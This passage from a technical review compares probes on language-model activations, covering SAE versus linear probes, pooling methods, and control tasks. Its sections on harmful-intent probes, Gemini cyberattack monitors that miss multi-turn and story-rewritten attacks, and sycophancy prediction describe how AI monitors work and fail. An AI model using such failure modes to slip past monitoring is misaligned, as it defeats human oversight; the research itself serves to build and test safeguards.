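Random label noise is thus largely another form of data scarcity, at least for this probe, so it makes sense that SAE probes failed both tests. The SAE probe in the noise test used 128 latents from the narrowest dictionary. It beat logistic regression on many individual tasks, but Kantamneni and colleagues report that it performed poorly as the noise increased.

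The other methods should differ in how they react to flipped labels. A classifier that uses a single nearest neighbour copies that neighbour's label even when it is flipped, so it is wrong at least 30% of the time at $\rho = 0.3$. A vote of 25 neighbours that all truly belong to the right class is wrong only about 2% of the time. In boosting, texts with flipped labels have the largest remaining errors, so later trees increasingly fit the mistakes. Small trees, a low learning rate or early stopping would limit this. A neural network also fits the flipped labels if it trains for long enough. These predictions are based on how the methods work, and the benchmark has no published curves to check them against.

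Real label errors are rarely random. If annotators tend to mark long sentences as ungrammatical, a probe that relies on length will score well on validation data they labelled, and the formula for random flips no longer applies. Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. For example, "Rub the cloth on the baby torn" is labelled grammatical. The researchers had three large language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label in 25% of cases. Human speakers had disagreed with 13% of labels in an earlier check, so some of the 25% may be the language models' own errors.

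On the disputed sentences, a single SAE latent that responds to ungrammatical text matched the majority verdict more often than an SAE probe with 128 latents did, and much more often than logistic regression. This does not show an overall advantage for SAEs, because all three had about the same accuracy on the full 1,000 sentences, so the single latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. Checking the sentences that logistic regression confidently classified as ungrammatical, despite their labels, also revealed mislabelled ones.

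### A latent that only works in English

For the shifted-text test, the researchers altered eight tasks. For two, they used harder published versions of the same questions (whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether it answers a question). For three phrase-detection tasks, they used text in a different language. The last three tasks are about historical figures, whose names were spelled differently or replaced with those of cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe on the altered texts. With 300 balanced test texts, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.026, so small differences on any one task could be due to chance, and eight is a small number of tasks to average over.

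An SAE probe can fail when text changes language. The AUC of the "living room" latent falls from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 after translation into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase "living room" into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its automatic description does not indicate that it depends on language.

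They tested another explanation, that SAE probes rely on irrelevant latents that happen to match the training labels. For three tasks, they took the eight latents that differed most between the classes and used o1, an OpenAI model, to rank them by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the question-answering task. It didn't help on the third task, classifying whether a historical figure was a politician. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents are at most a minor part of the problem.

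The rankings by description were also unreliable. For "living room", o1 ranked a latent described as about laboratory equipment last, yet that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on French text, at 0.65. Its lead over the "living room" latent is well within sampling error. Still, an unrelated latent should have an AUC close to 0.5, so either its description is wrong or the French texts contain some accidental cue.

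### Harmful requests under new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar failure in 2025 on a task closer to practical monitoring. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to detect users who want help with something harmful, including when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals. The label depends only on the user's intent, not on whether the model complies.

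The researchers changed requests so that their wording was a poor guide to the answer. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned other harmful-looking requests into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 4,046 training prompts used four jailbreaks and two innocent transformations. The 3,850 shifted test prompts came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new transformations, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

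A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and shifted prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit the training set. About 20 latents could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind but clearly worse on the shifted ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's approximate reconstructions of the activations. This probe could use every entry of the reconstructions, so it was not limited to a few latents. It still did significantly worse on shifted prompts than a probe on the original activations, so using only a few latents does not fully explain the loss in performance. The result suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

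Smith and colleagues presented these results as informal research notes and point out that the test was unfair to SAEs in one way. SAE latents had helped them find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which they then removed. Without that cleaning, the linear probe might have learned those differences and done worse on the shifted set. The researchers think they could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time. The team later gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and several negative findings by others.

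### Personal data, from synthetic to real messages

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the opposite result. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, built the system with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that later deployed it. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, and Goodfire published most of the comparisons as charts without exact figures.

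The probes had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent. The team could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so it trained the probes on messages written by a language model and tested them on real messages from Rakuten. The probes classified every token, using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B or the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer.

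SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did, and their performance dropped less between synthetic and real text. They were also more robust when the team labelled some of the personal data in the training set as the wrong type, such as a phone number as an address. This noise is milder than the benchmark's, because the label still correctly marks the token as personal data. The main exception was a test on English-only synthetic data, where SAE probes had no advantage. The team also fine-tuned a small language model for the task. It matched the SAE probe when a prediction had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough.

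Goodfire suggests several reasons for the disagreement with earlier work: a larger shift, a smaller dictionary (32,768 latents), single-token classification, and Japanese text, which Llama-3.1-8B supports poorly. The English-only result is consistent with the explanation about Japanese, but the comparison between languages used different SAEs and, for Japanese, a different version of the model.

The type of classifier is another possible reason. The SAE probe used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the raw-activation probe used XGBoost. Trees should work better on latents than on raw activations, for the reasons given earlier. The team also tried logistic regression and reports that tree methods were best for both inputs, but it doesn't say whether it compared them on synthetic or real messages. Logistic regression could do slightly worse on synthetic data and still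 cope better with the shift. The classifier is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the SAE probe also beat attention probes on raw activations, and those probes use weighted sums instead of trees. The result is good evidence that SAE probes can be the better choice for some tasks, but one task is too little evidence to overturn the average over 113 tasks. A company with a similar problem should test both kinds of probe on its own data.

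### Essays from an unfamiliar collection

Raw-activation probes can also fail badly when the text changes. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict foreign-language learners' proficiency from their essays. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, and activations from seven text-embedding models. They trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth, holding out each collection in turn.

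The probes were scored by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance agreement. The average over all probes fell about 35%, from 0.587 on familiar collections to 0.379 on unfamiliar ones. The score of an XGBoost model that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over this model shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

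This study is one of the few to give separate figures for different kinds of probe under shift. The table averages each probe's score at its best layer over the seven models:

| Probe | Familiar collections | Unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.651 | 0.429 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.651 | 0.451 |
| Logistic regression | 0.654 | 0.436 |
| Neural network predicting a number | 0.646 | 0.431 |
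| Neural network predicting a class | 0.677 | 0.431 |

Ordinal regression is a linear probe that allows unequal steps between levels. The network that predicts a class leads on familiar collections but loses its lead on unfamiliar ones, where all five probes are within 0.022 of each other. Their order there depends on a single language model. The other network trained poorly on the smallest model and would come first, at 0.458, if that model were excluded. On this evidence, neither linear nor non-linear probes are reliably more robust.

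The make-up of the collections partly explains the failure. Of 806 essays in the Italian collection, only two are above the lower intermediate level, while one of the English collections has a single essay below it. A probe that recognises the language or the essay topic can therefore guess the level fairly well without assessing the writing, but this stops working on a new collection. The collections also used different rating methods, so even a perfect judge of language ability would disagree with some of the ratings.

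The harmful-intent probes had more helpful training data because the researchers deliberately put harmful-looking text in both classes. The contrast suggests that a probe's performance on shifted data depends more on how varied its training examples are than on whether it is linear or a neural network, though no study has tested the two factors together.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

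A shift can also change which concepts appear together without introducing new ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear probes are vulnerable to this if a language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The concepts must then share directions, which is called superposition.

Suppose three concepts add $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ to an activation with two entries, and every text contains exactly two of them. The probe must detect the first concept. In the training data, positives contain the first and second concepts, at $(2, 1)$, and negatives contain the second and third, at $(2, 0)$. Logistic regression learns the weights $(0, 1)$ and separates the classes perfectly. A new text with the first and third concepts lies at $(2, -1)$ and scores $-1$, so the probe wrongly ranks it below the negatives, which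 score 0. Even with such texts in the training data, no linear probe could separate the classes, because the negatives lie exactly halfway between the two kinds of positive.

If each concept had its own entry, the same training texts would lie at $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. Logistic regression would learn weights proportional to $(1, 0, -1)$, and the new text at $(1, 0, 1)$ would correctly score above the negatives.

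A method that is given the three directions, and the fact that each text contains two of them, can also identify which two are present in the crowded version. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, holding back some combinations for the test. Using the true directions to search for the few concepts that best matched each activation was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. When the method learned the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it learned the directions poorly and did worse than the linear probe. Probes on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any of these sizes.

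The researchers traced the SAEs' failure mainly to their dictionaries. When they kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its one-step encoder with a separate search for each activation, the results hardly improved, because many dictionary items pointed in the wrong directions.

They then tried their method on real activations, using eight text-classification datasets. These are the average accuracies:

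| Model | Search with a learned dictionary | SAE probe | Linear probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

The search beat the linear probe by less than 0.2 percentage points on both models, and on Gemma-2-2B it was ahead on six of the eight datasets. This is a small gain, given that the search solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation. On Gemma-2-2B the linear probe beat the SAE probe by a full percentage point, consistent with the larger benchmark.

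These test texts were all of the same kind as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts, so they observed large failures of linear probes only on artificial data. How often such failures occur in a real language model depends on how many concepts it represents and how much their directions overlap, and neither is known.

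## Reading many tokens instead of one

Most of the probes compared so far use one activation per text, taken at the last token. The language model computes that activation to predict the next token, so it may contain little about an earlier word that doesn't help with the prediction. One task in Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark is to predict whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. In "INWOOD BASKETBALL COURTS", the first word is the informative one, but the last token comes from "COURTS". Logistic regression on the last token has an AUC of 0.780 on this task, while a probe that combines all the tokens reaches 0.872.

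### Four kinds of pooling

Pooling means turning the activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of a text's $n$ tokens into a single vector or score. The simplest case keeps only the last activation. These are the usual options:

| Pooling | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $w \cdot a_n + b$ |
| Mean | $w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_t a_t + b$ |
| Maximum | $w \cdot m + b$, where $m_j = \max_t a_{tj}$ |
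| Attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot a_t) + b$, where $\alpha_t = e^{q \cdot a_t} \big/ \sum_u e^{q \cdot a_u}$ |

An attention probe learns two vectors. The vector $v$ gives each token a score, as a linear probe would, and $q$ determines the weight $\alpha_t$ of each token. These weights are positive and add up to 1. On Gemma-2-9B the two vectors have 7,168 entries in total, compared with 3,584 for a linear probe. For a text of one token, $\alpha_1 = 1$ and the attention probe is a linear probe.

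Suppose one token in a text of 200 has a score of 10, and the others have independent random scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Mean pooling divides the signal by 200, which leaves 0.05. The average of the random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the AUC against texts without the signal is only 0.69. Now let $q \cdot a_t$ be 8 higher for the important token than for the rest. Its attention weight is

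$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 199} = 0.94,$$

so the text scores about 9.4, and the AUC is practically 1.

In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same token has an attention weight of only 0.003, because the small weights of all the other tokens add up. The text then scores about 0.03, far below any threshold that would suit short texts. Attention that can pick out one token among 200 can therefore still fail on a very long input.

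Pooling increases the storage needed for training. With 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens each, storing every activation from one layer of Gemma-2-9B takes about 7.5 gigabytes at two bytes per number, while storing only the last token's activations for each text takes about 7 megabytes. Mean pooling avoids most of this storage because it needs only a running sum. Attention pooling needs the individual activations during training because $q$ keeps changing. After training, it needs only two running sums, one for the numerator and one for the denominator.

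### Why the maximum suits latents

Taking the maximum of each raw entry can combine values from unrelated tokens. Suppose a concept lies along the direction $(1, 1)$. One text has tokens at $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so the concept is present. Another has tokens at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, neither of which contains the concept. The maximum of each entry is $(1, 1)$ for both texts, so no probe on the pooled vector can distinguish them. Mean pooling distinguishes them, because the averages are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0)$.

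If we rotate the axes so that one runs along $(1, 1)$, the maximum on that axis separates the two texts, since it is 1.41 for the first and 0 for the second. Raw entries are unlikely to line up with concepts in this way, but each SAE latent has its own axis. A latent's activation is never negative and is zero on most tokens. The maximum of the "living room" latent over a text is therefore its strongest activation in that text.

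A probe can also score each token and then take the highest score, $\max_t (w \cdot a_t)$. This avoids mixing entries from different tokens and does not depend on the choice of axes, but longer texts are more likely to cause false alarms. If the random scores described above follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 4 flags about 0.6% of ordinary 200-token texts and practically every ordinary text of 900,000 tokens.

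### SAE probes and a stronger baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues used pooling to investigate why earlier work had favoured SAE probes. They took the maximum of each latent over all tokens, kept 128 latents, and counted the tasks on which the SAE probe beat the baseline:

| SAE probe | Baseline on raw activations | Tasks won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
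| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

The third comparison used whichever kind of pooling had the higher validation AUC, chosen separately for each side. The percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 out of 46 tasks, although the paper's text gives the number as 60. The fall from nine wins to four is only five tasks, so another selection of tasks could make it noticeably larger or smaller. But most of the apparent gain from max-pooled latents came from using more tokens, which the raw-activation probe had not been given.

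Attention pooling doesn't help on every task:

| Question | Last token | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Is the place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.872 |
| Is the text hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.812 |
| Was the historical figure a politician? | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| Did a person or ChatGPT-3.5 write the text? | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| Do the two sentences mean the same? | 0.891 | 0.867 |

The last token is a good place to compare two sentences because both are complete by then. An attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe only if some direction $q$ distinguishes the last token from the others, and there may be no such direction if the text has no end marker. With about a thousand labels, the attention probe's extra weights also increase the risk of overfitting. This is a reason to try both kinds of pooling and choose between them on validation texts.

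In the Anthropic test by Bricken and colleagues, the SAE probe used the maximum of each latent across tokens, and the baseline used the maximum of each raw activation entry. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum works poorly on raw activations, so the baseline was probably too weak. They also note that the test used a single dataset, which could be one of the few where SAE probes really are better. They did not have access to that dataset, so they could not test either explanation directly.

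In Gallifant and colleagues' comparison, only the SAE probes pooled the tokens. These probes also used the whole dictionary instead of a selection of latents, and set each pooled latent to 1 if it was above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. When Kantamneni and colleagues added such a threshold to their pooled SAE probes, AUC fell. Those probes kept 128 latents, so the result doesn't show whether thresholds help a probe that uses the whole dictionary.

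In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling. Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both examined pooling, so its presence in one study cannot explain why their results differ. Attributing the difference to the baselines would require repeating the comparison with the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% supports the narrower claim that, within one study, a better baseline removed about half of the SAE wins.

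### Very long inputs to Gemini

Google DeepMind faced the problem of length when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made these long prompts by surrounding a short request with entire code repositories. A request of 100 tokens would make up about 0.01% of such a prompt.

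They compared several ways of turning token activations into a score:

- The mean-pooled linear probe averages $s_t = w \cdot a_t$ over all tokens.
- The moving-average probe is trained in the same way, but at test time it computes $e_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1}$ and uses the highest $e_t$. An earlier team had proposed it for long inputs.
- The attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_t$. It then applies attention pooling to these vectors with several "heads", each with its own $q$ and $v$, and adds up the results.
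- MultiMax uses the same kind of network but replaces attention with a maximum for each head $h$, so the score is $\sum_h \max_t (v_h \cdot y_t)$.
- The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest one.

The researchers also gave AlphaEvolve the attention probe as a starting point. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. All figures below are percentages. The last column is a weighted error over nine test sets, with a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counting ten times as much as a missed attack.

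| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Jailbroken attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 3.0 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8 | 1.7 | 11.3 | 2.53 |
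| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 2.04 |

Mean pooling missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of them and raised no false alarms on ordinary long prompts, although the paper describes its problem on long inputs as excessive false alarms. The missed attacks fit the dilution in the 900,000-token example above. MultiMax, which takes a maximum, found almost all the attacks but raised more false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The researchers had set every threshold on short prompts, which have far fewer tokens that could produce a high score by chance.

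Rolling attention limits both problems. The important token shares attention weight with only nine others in its window, so the length of the prompt no longer dilutes it. Averaging over the window also dampens isolated high scores. In the earlier example, the average of 10 random scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the highest of 900,000 such averages would be about 1.5, well below a threshold of 4.

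Training on long prompts also solved the attention probe's problem, but it took 22 times the resources because activations for a million tokens no longer fit in the processors' memory. Rolling attention and AlphaEvolve's probe came close to the same weighted error without any long training prompts. When the researchers resampled their 100 training runs per design, both were reliably better than the linear and ordinary attention probes, but neither was reliably better than the other. Ordinary attention probes did very well on public datasets where training and test texts were alike, so the rolling window matters mainly when inputs are much longer than those in training.

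None of these probes is a complete safeguard. Rolling attention missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error by using the probe for clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and was slightly more accurate, though the error bars were wide.

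### Predicting sycophancy early in a reply

A monitor may need a prediction before the text is complete. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would give in to a user who kept disagreeing with it. In some of the roughly 14,000 conversations, the user insisted on a false claim, and in the others the user opposed a position the model had to defend. The probes made their predictions from the preceding conversation and the first 5% to 10% of the model's reply.

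The researchers fitted logistic regression and difference-of-means probes to three inputs: the current token's activation, the average activation since the reply began, and the average activation since the conversation began. The average over the conversation includes the user's objections, but each new token changes it very little. The average over the reply responds faster but covers only a few dozen tokens at that point.

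A seventh baseline was a transformer block, the type of layer language models are built from, trained to combine the activations. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the two models tested, the block has about 55 million weights, compared with about 2,000 for logistic regression.

A difference-of-means probe on a learned summary of 128 numbers per token had the highest balanced accuracy in both settings and on both models, ahead of all these probes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the network that computes this summary to predict both the summary's next value and whether the model would give in. The summary was much less useful when the network was trained without labels for whether the model gave in.

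The summary network is built around a transformer block of nearly the same design as the seventh baseline, so greater flexibility cannot explain why it did better. The additional training objective, the compression to 128 numbers or the different training schedule could explain the difference. The error bars reflect only random variation between training runs, and the test sets had just 138 and 215 conversations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reported the accuracies in bar charts without exact figures, so readers can't tell precisely how much averaging improves accuracy over reading a single token.

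### Pooling against flexibility

The two linear probes for Gemini show the effect of pooling most clearly, because they differ only in how they combine token scores at test time. On short prompts, changing from the mean to the highest moving average cut the share of jailbroken attacks missed from 70% to 3%, while false alarms on ordinary short prompts stayed at about 1%. On long prompts, the probe using the highest moving average caught nearly all the attacks, but false alarms rose from 0.5% to 13.6%, which is why the weighted error rose. Changing from ordinary to rolling attention, which also mainly changes the pooling, lowered the weighted error from 3.53% to 2.64%.

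The gain from a more flexible classifier is harder to isolate. On short prompts, the attention probe with its neural network had a lower rate of ordinary false alarms than the linear moving average (0.3% versus 1.0%) and missed fewer attacks (10.0% versus 11.4%). Learned attention weights could account for some or all of these improvements. The main results include neither a neural network with mean pooling nor an attention probe without a network, either of which would help to separate the two effects.

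The other evidence gives little reason to expect a more flexible probe to help much on its own. On single activations, small neural networks were the best probe less often than logistic regression in the 113-task benchmark. On the Manhattan task, adding a second weight vector raised AUC by 0.092 without any neural network. A researcher whose texts vary in length should therefore try several kinds of pooling with a linear probe before adding hidden layers, and should set the threshold on texts of the same length as those the probe will classify.

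## What a high probe score shows about the model

A high AUC on fresh texts shows that a probe can predict the label from the activations, at least for texts of that kind. The score alone doesn't show that the model represents the concept behind the label, or that it uses such a representation when it answers.

If the positive film reviews in a dataset are much shorter than the negative ones, a probe for positive reviews may reach an AUC of 0.98 by detecting only length. Now suppose the model stores sentiment in two entries of the activation, but later layers use only one of them. A probe on the other entry can have an AUC of 1, although setting that entry to zero would not change the output.

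Around 2019, researchers studying grammar in language models also worried that a probe might learn the task from its own training labels and need little information from the model. They disagreed about how to detect this, and therefore about whether to prefer linear or neural-network probes.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation, choosing among 45 tags. They then built a control task:

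1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe to predict the random tags.

Grammar is no help with random tags. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its activation and recalling the tag that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

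$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

A linear probe scores 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on randomly assigned tags, which it can only memorise, a gap of 26.0 percentage points. For a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the scores are 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The network's lead on the real tags is 0.1 points, or about 40 of the 40,000 words used for evaluation. Because the network is far better at memorising, that lead may come from memorised words.

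| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The last two probes each have about 10,700 weights and differ only in the network's ReLU step. That step raises accuracy by 16.6 points on the random tags but by only 0.2 on the real ones. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe can memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the usual way to constrain a probing network, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

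In a harder task, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence, such as the verb for a subject. For pairs of words, the nearest equivalent of a linear probe is a bilinear probe, which multiplies the two words' activations together through a table of weights. It found 89.0% of the parents, compared with 93.9% for a network with two hidden layers. When Hewitt and Liang chose settings for high selectivity, the network was still more accurate, at 92.8% against 91.0%, but its selectivity was only 3.0, compared with 7.9 for the bilinear probe. They infer that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract. With selectivity that low, memorisation of how particular words usually behave could also explain part of the network's lead.

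Selectivity can change the comparison between layers too. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, and that its probe relies on this. A probe on an untrained network that mixed ELMo's word vectors at random was nearly as accurate as the second layer's, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

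Selectivity cannot show whether a probe memorised the real tags, because accuracy on random tags measures only what the probe is able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang looked for more direct evidence by comparing the errors of ten neural-network probes and ten linear probes. The neural networks more often mistook names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals. One explanation is that a neural-network probe combines separate signs that a word is a name and that it ends in "s", producing a distinction that the language model itself did not represent.

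### Description length

Two probes can have the same accuracy even though one had to work much harder for it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this effort into a number. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label of text $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the labels cost

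$$-\sum_i \log_2 p_i \ \text{ bits}.$$

A label takes almost no bits to send when the probe predicts it confidently and correctly, and one bit when the probe gives it a 50% chance. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also has to include the bits needed to describe it.

One way to account for how much data a probe needs is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe, then she and the receiver train the same probe on it and use that probe for the next block, retraining after every block. Suppose there are 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take 100 bits to send. If a probe trained on those 100 gives each remaining correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 137 bits, for a total of 237. Now suppose that with different activations the probe learns nothing until it has 500 labels, and then gives each correct label a probability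 of 0.95. The total is $100 + 400 + 37 = 537$ bits. The first total is lower because the first set of activations makes the label much easier to learn, even though the second probe ends up more accurate.

The other way is to send the probe's weights explicitly, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. Training the probe to minimize the total number of bits also removes hidden units that take more bits to send than they save in encoding the labels. Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with this method, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the tags without any probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

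| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, each word has the same vector in every sentence. This suits the random tags, but it means a probe cannot tell "love" the noun from "love" the verb, so accuracy is higher on the random tags. The code length is still shorter for the real tags. At layer 1, the trained probe needed 55 and 35 units in its hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

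Code length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the design of the probe. At layer 0, probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones for eight of the ten network sizes tested, but the random tags never had the shorter code length. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the probe's random initialization, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

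Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights, on seven tasks ranging from part-of-speech tagging to deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The block-by-block code was shorter for the trained model in all fourteen combinations of task and layer. The code with explicit weights was also shorter for the trained model in thirteen of them.

A short code shows that the label follows an easily learned pattern in the activations, but not that the pattern is the intended concept. If every positive text ended in a full stop and no negative one did, the labels would compress well even if the probe detected only the punctuation.

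### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of holding a probe back. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits that the activation $R$ reveals about the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - (\text{the probe's average log loss in bits}).$$

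Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe can have an average loss below $H(T \mid R)$ on the whole population of texts, so subtracting a probe's average loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label. With balanced yes-or-no labels, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.3 bits on new texts and a neural network has a loss of 0.2, the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about the label, and the linear probe's bound of 0.7 adds nothing. On this view, a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

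Mutual information is a poor measure of what most probing studies are meant to find out. A language model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. Encrypting the activations would leave their mutual information with the label unchanged but make them useless to any practical probe. The model's contribution is to put the information in a form that is easier to use, which is the reason Alain and Bengio gave for using linear probes.

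*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) has the same problem. It aims to find which parts of an activation encode a property, but it ranks its probes by their estimates of mutual information, and it acknowledges that this ranking doesn't measure where the property is encoded.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. These tasks give each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, whereas a word's real part of speech can change with context. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words, which has little in common with grammar. They prefer to keep the real labels and replace the activations with a control version. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that this disagreement matters less than it seems, because randomising the labels and randomising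 the activations are effectively the same control.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity appears to fail. Its probe prompts the language model itself, and other tests in the paper suggested that this method added little ability of its own. Yet the probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags, so selectivity would rank it worst of the probes compared. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations contain nothing relevant to a random task. Activations do identify the word, which is most of what the task requires.

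These positions lead to different choices of probe. Hewitt and Liang's results favour a linear probe for parts of speech, where a network gains almost nothing, and a small or heavily penalised network for sentence structure. The choice matters less under Voita and Titov's method, because a network's complexity adds to its code length. Pimentel and colleagues would use whichever probe has the lowest loss on new text. The advice seldom conflicts on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, because logistic regression was the simplest probe and most often had the highest AUC. The dispute doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working spam filter or monitor, because a well-tested probe that has memorised useful facts is good enough for that purpose.

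### Random labels, positions and word counts

Many recent studies check a probe by training it on random labels, usually with a separate label for each text. Nothing learned from the training texts then helps with new ones, so every probe should have an AUC near 0.5 on new texts, even if it fits its training labels perfectly. This check can reveal a leak between training and test data, but not memorisation of recurring words. Hewitt and Liang's test can detect such memorisation because it gives a word the same random tag each time it appears.

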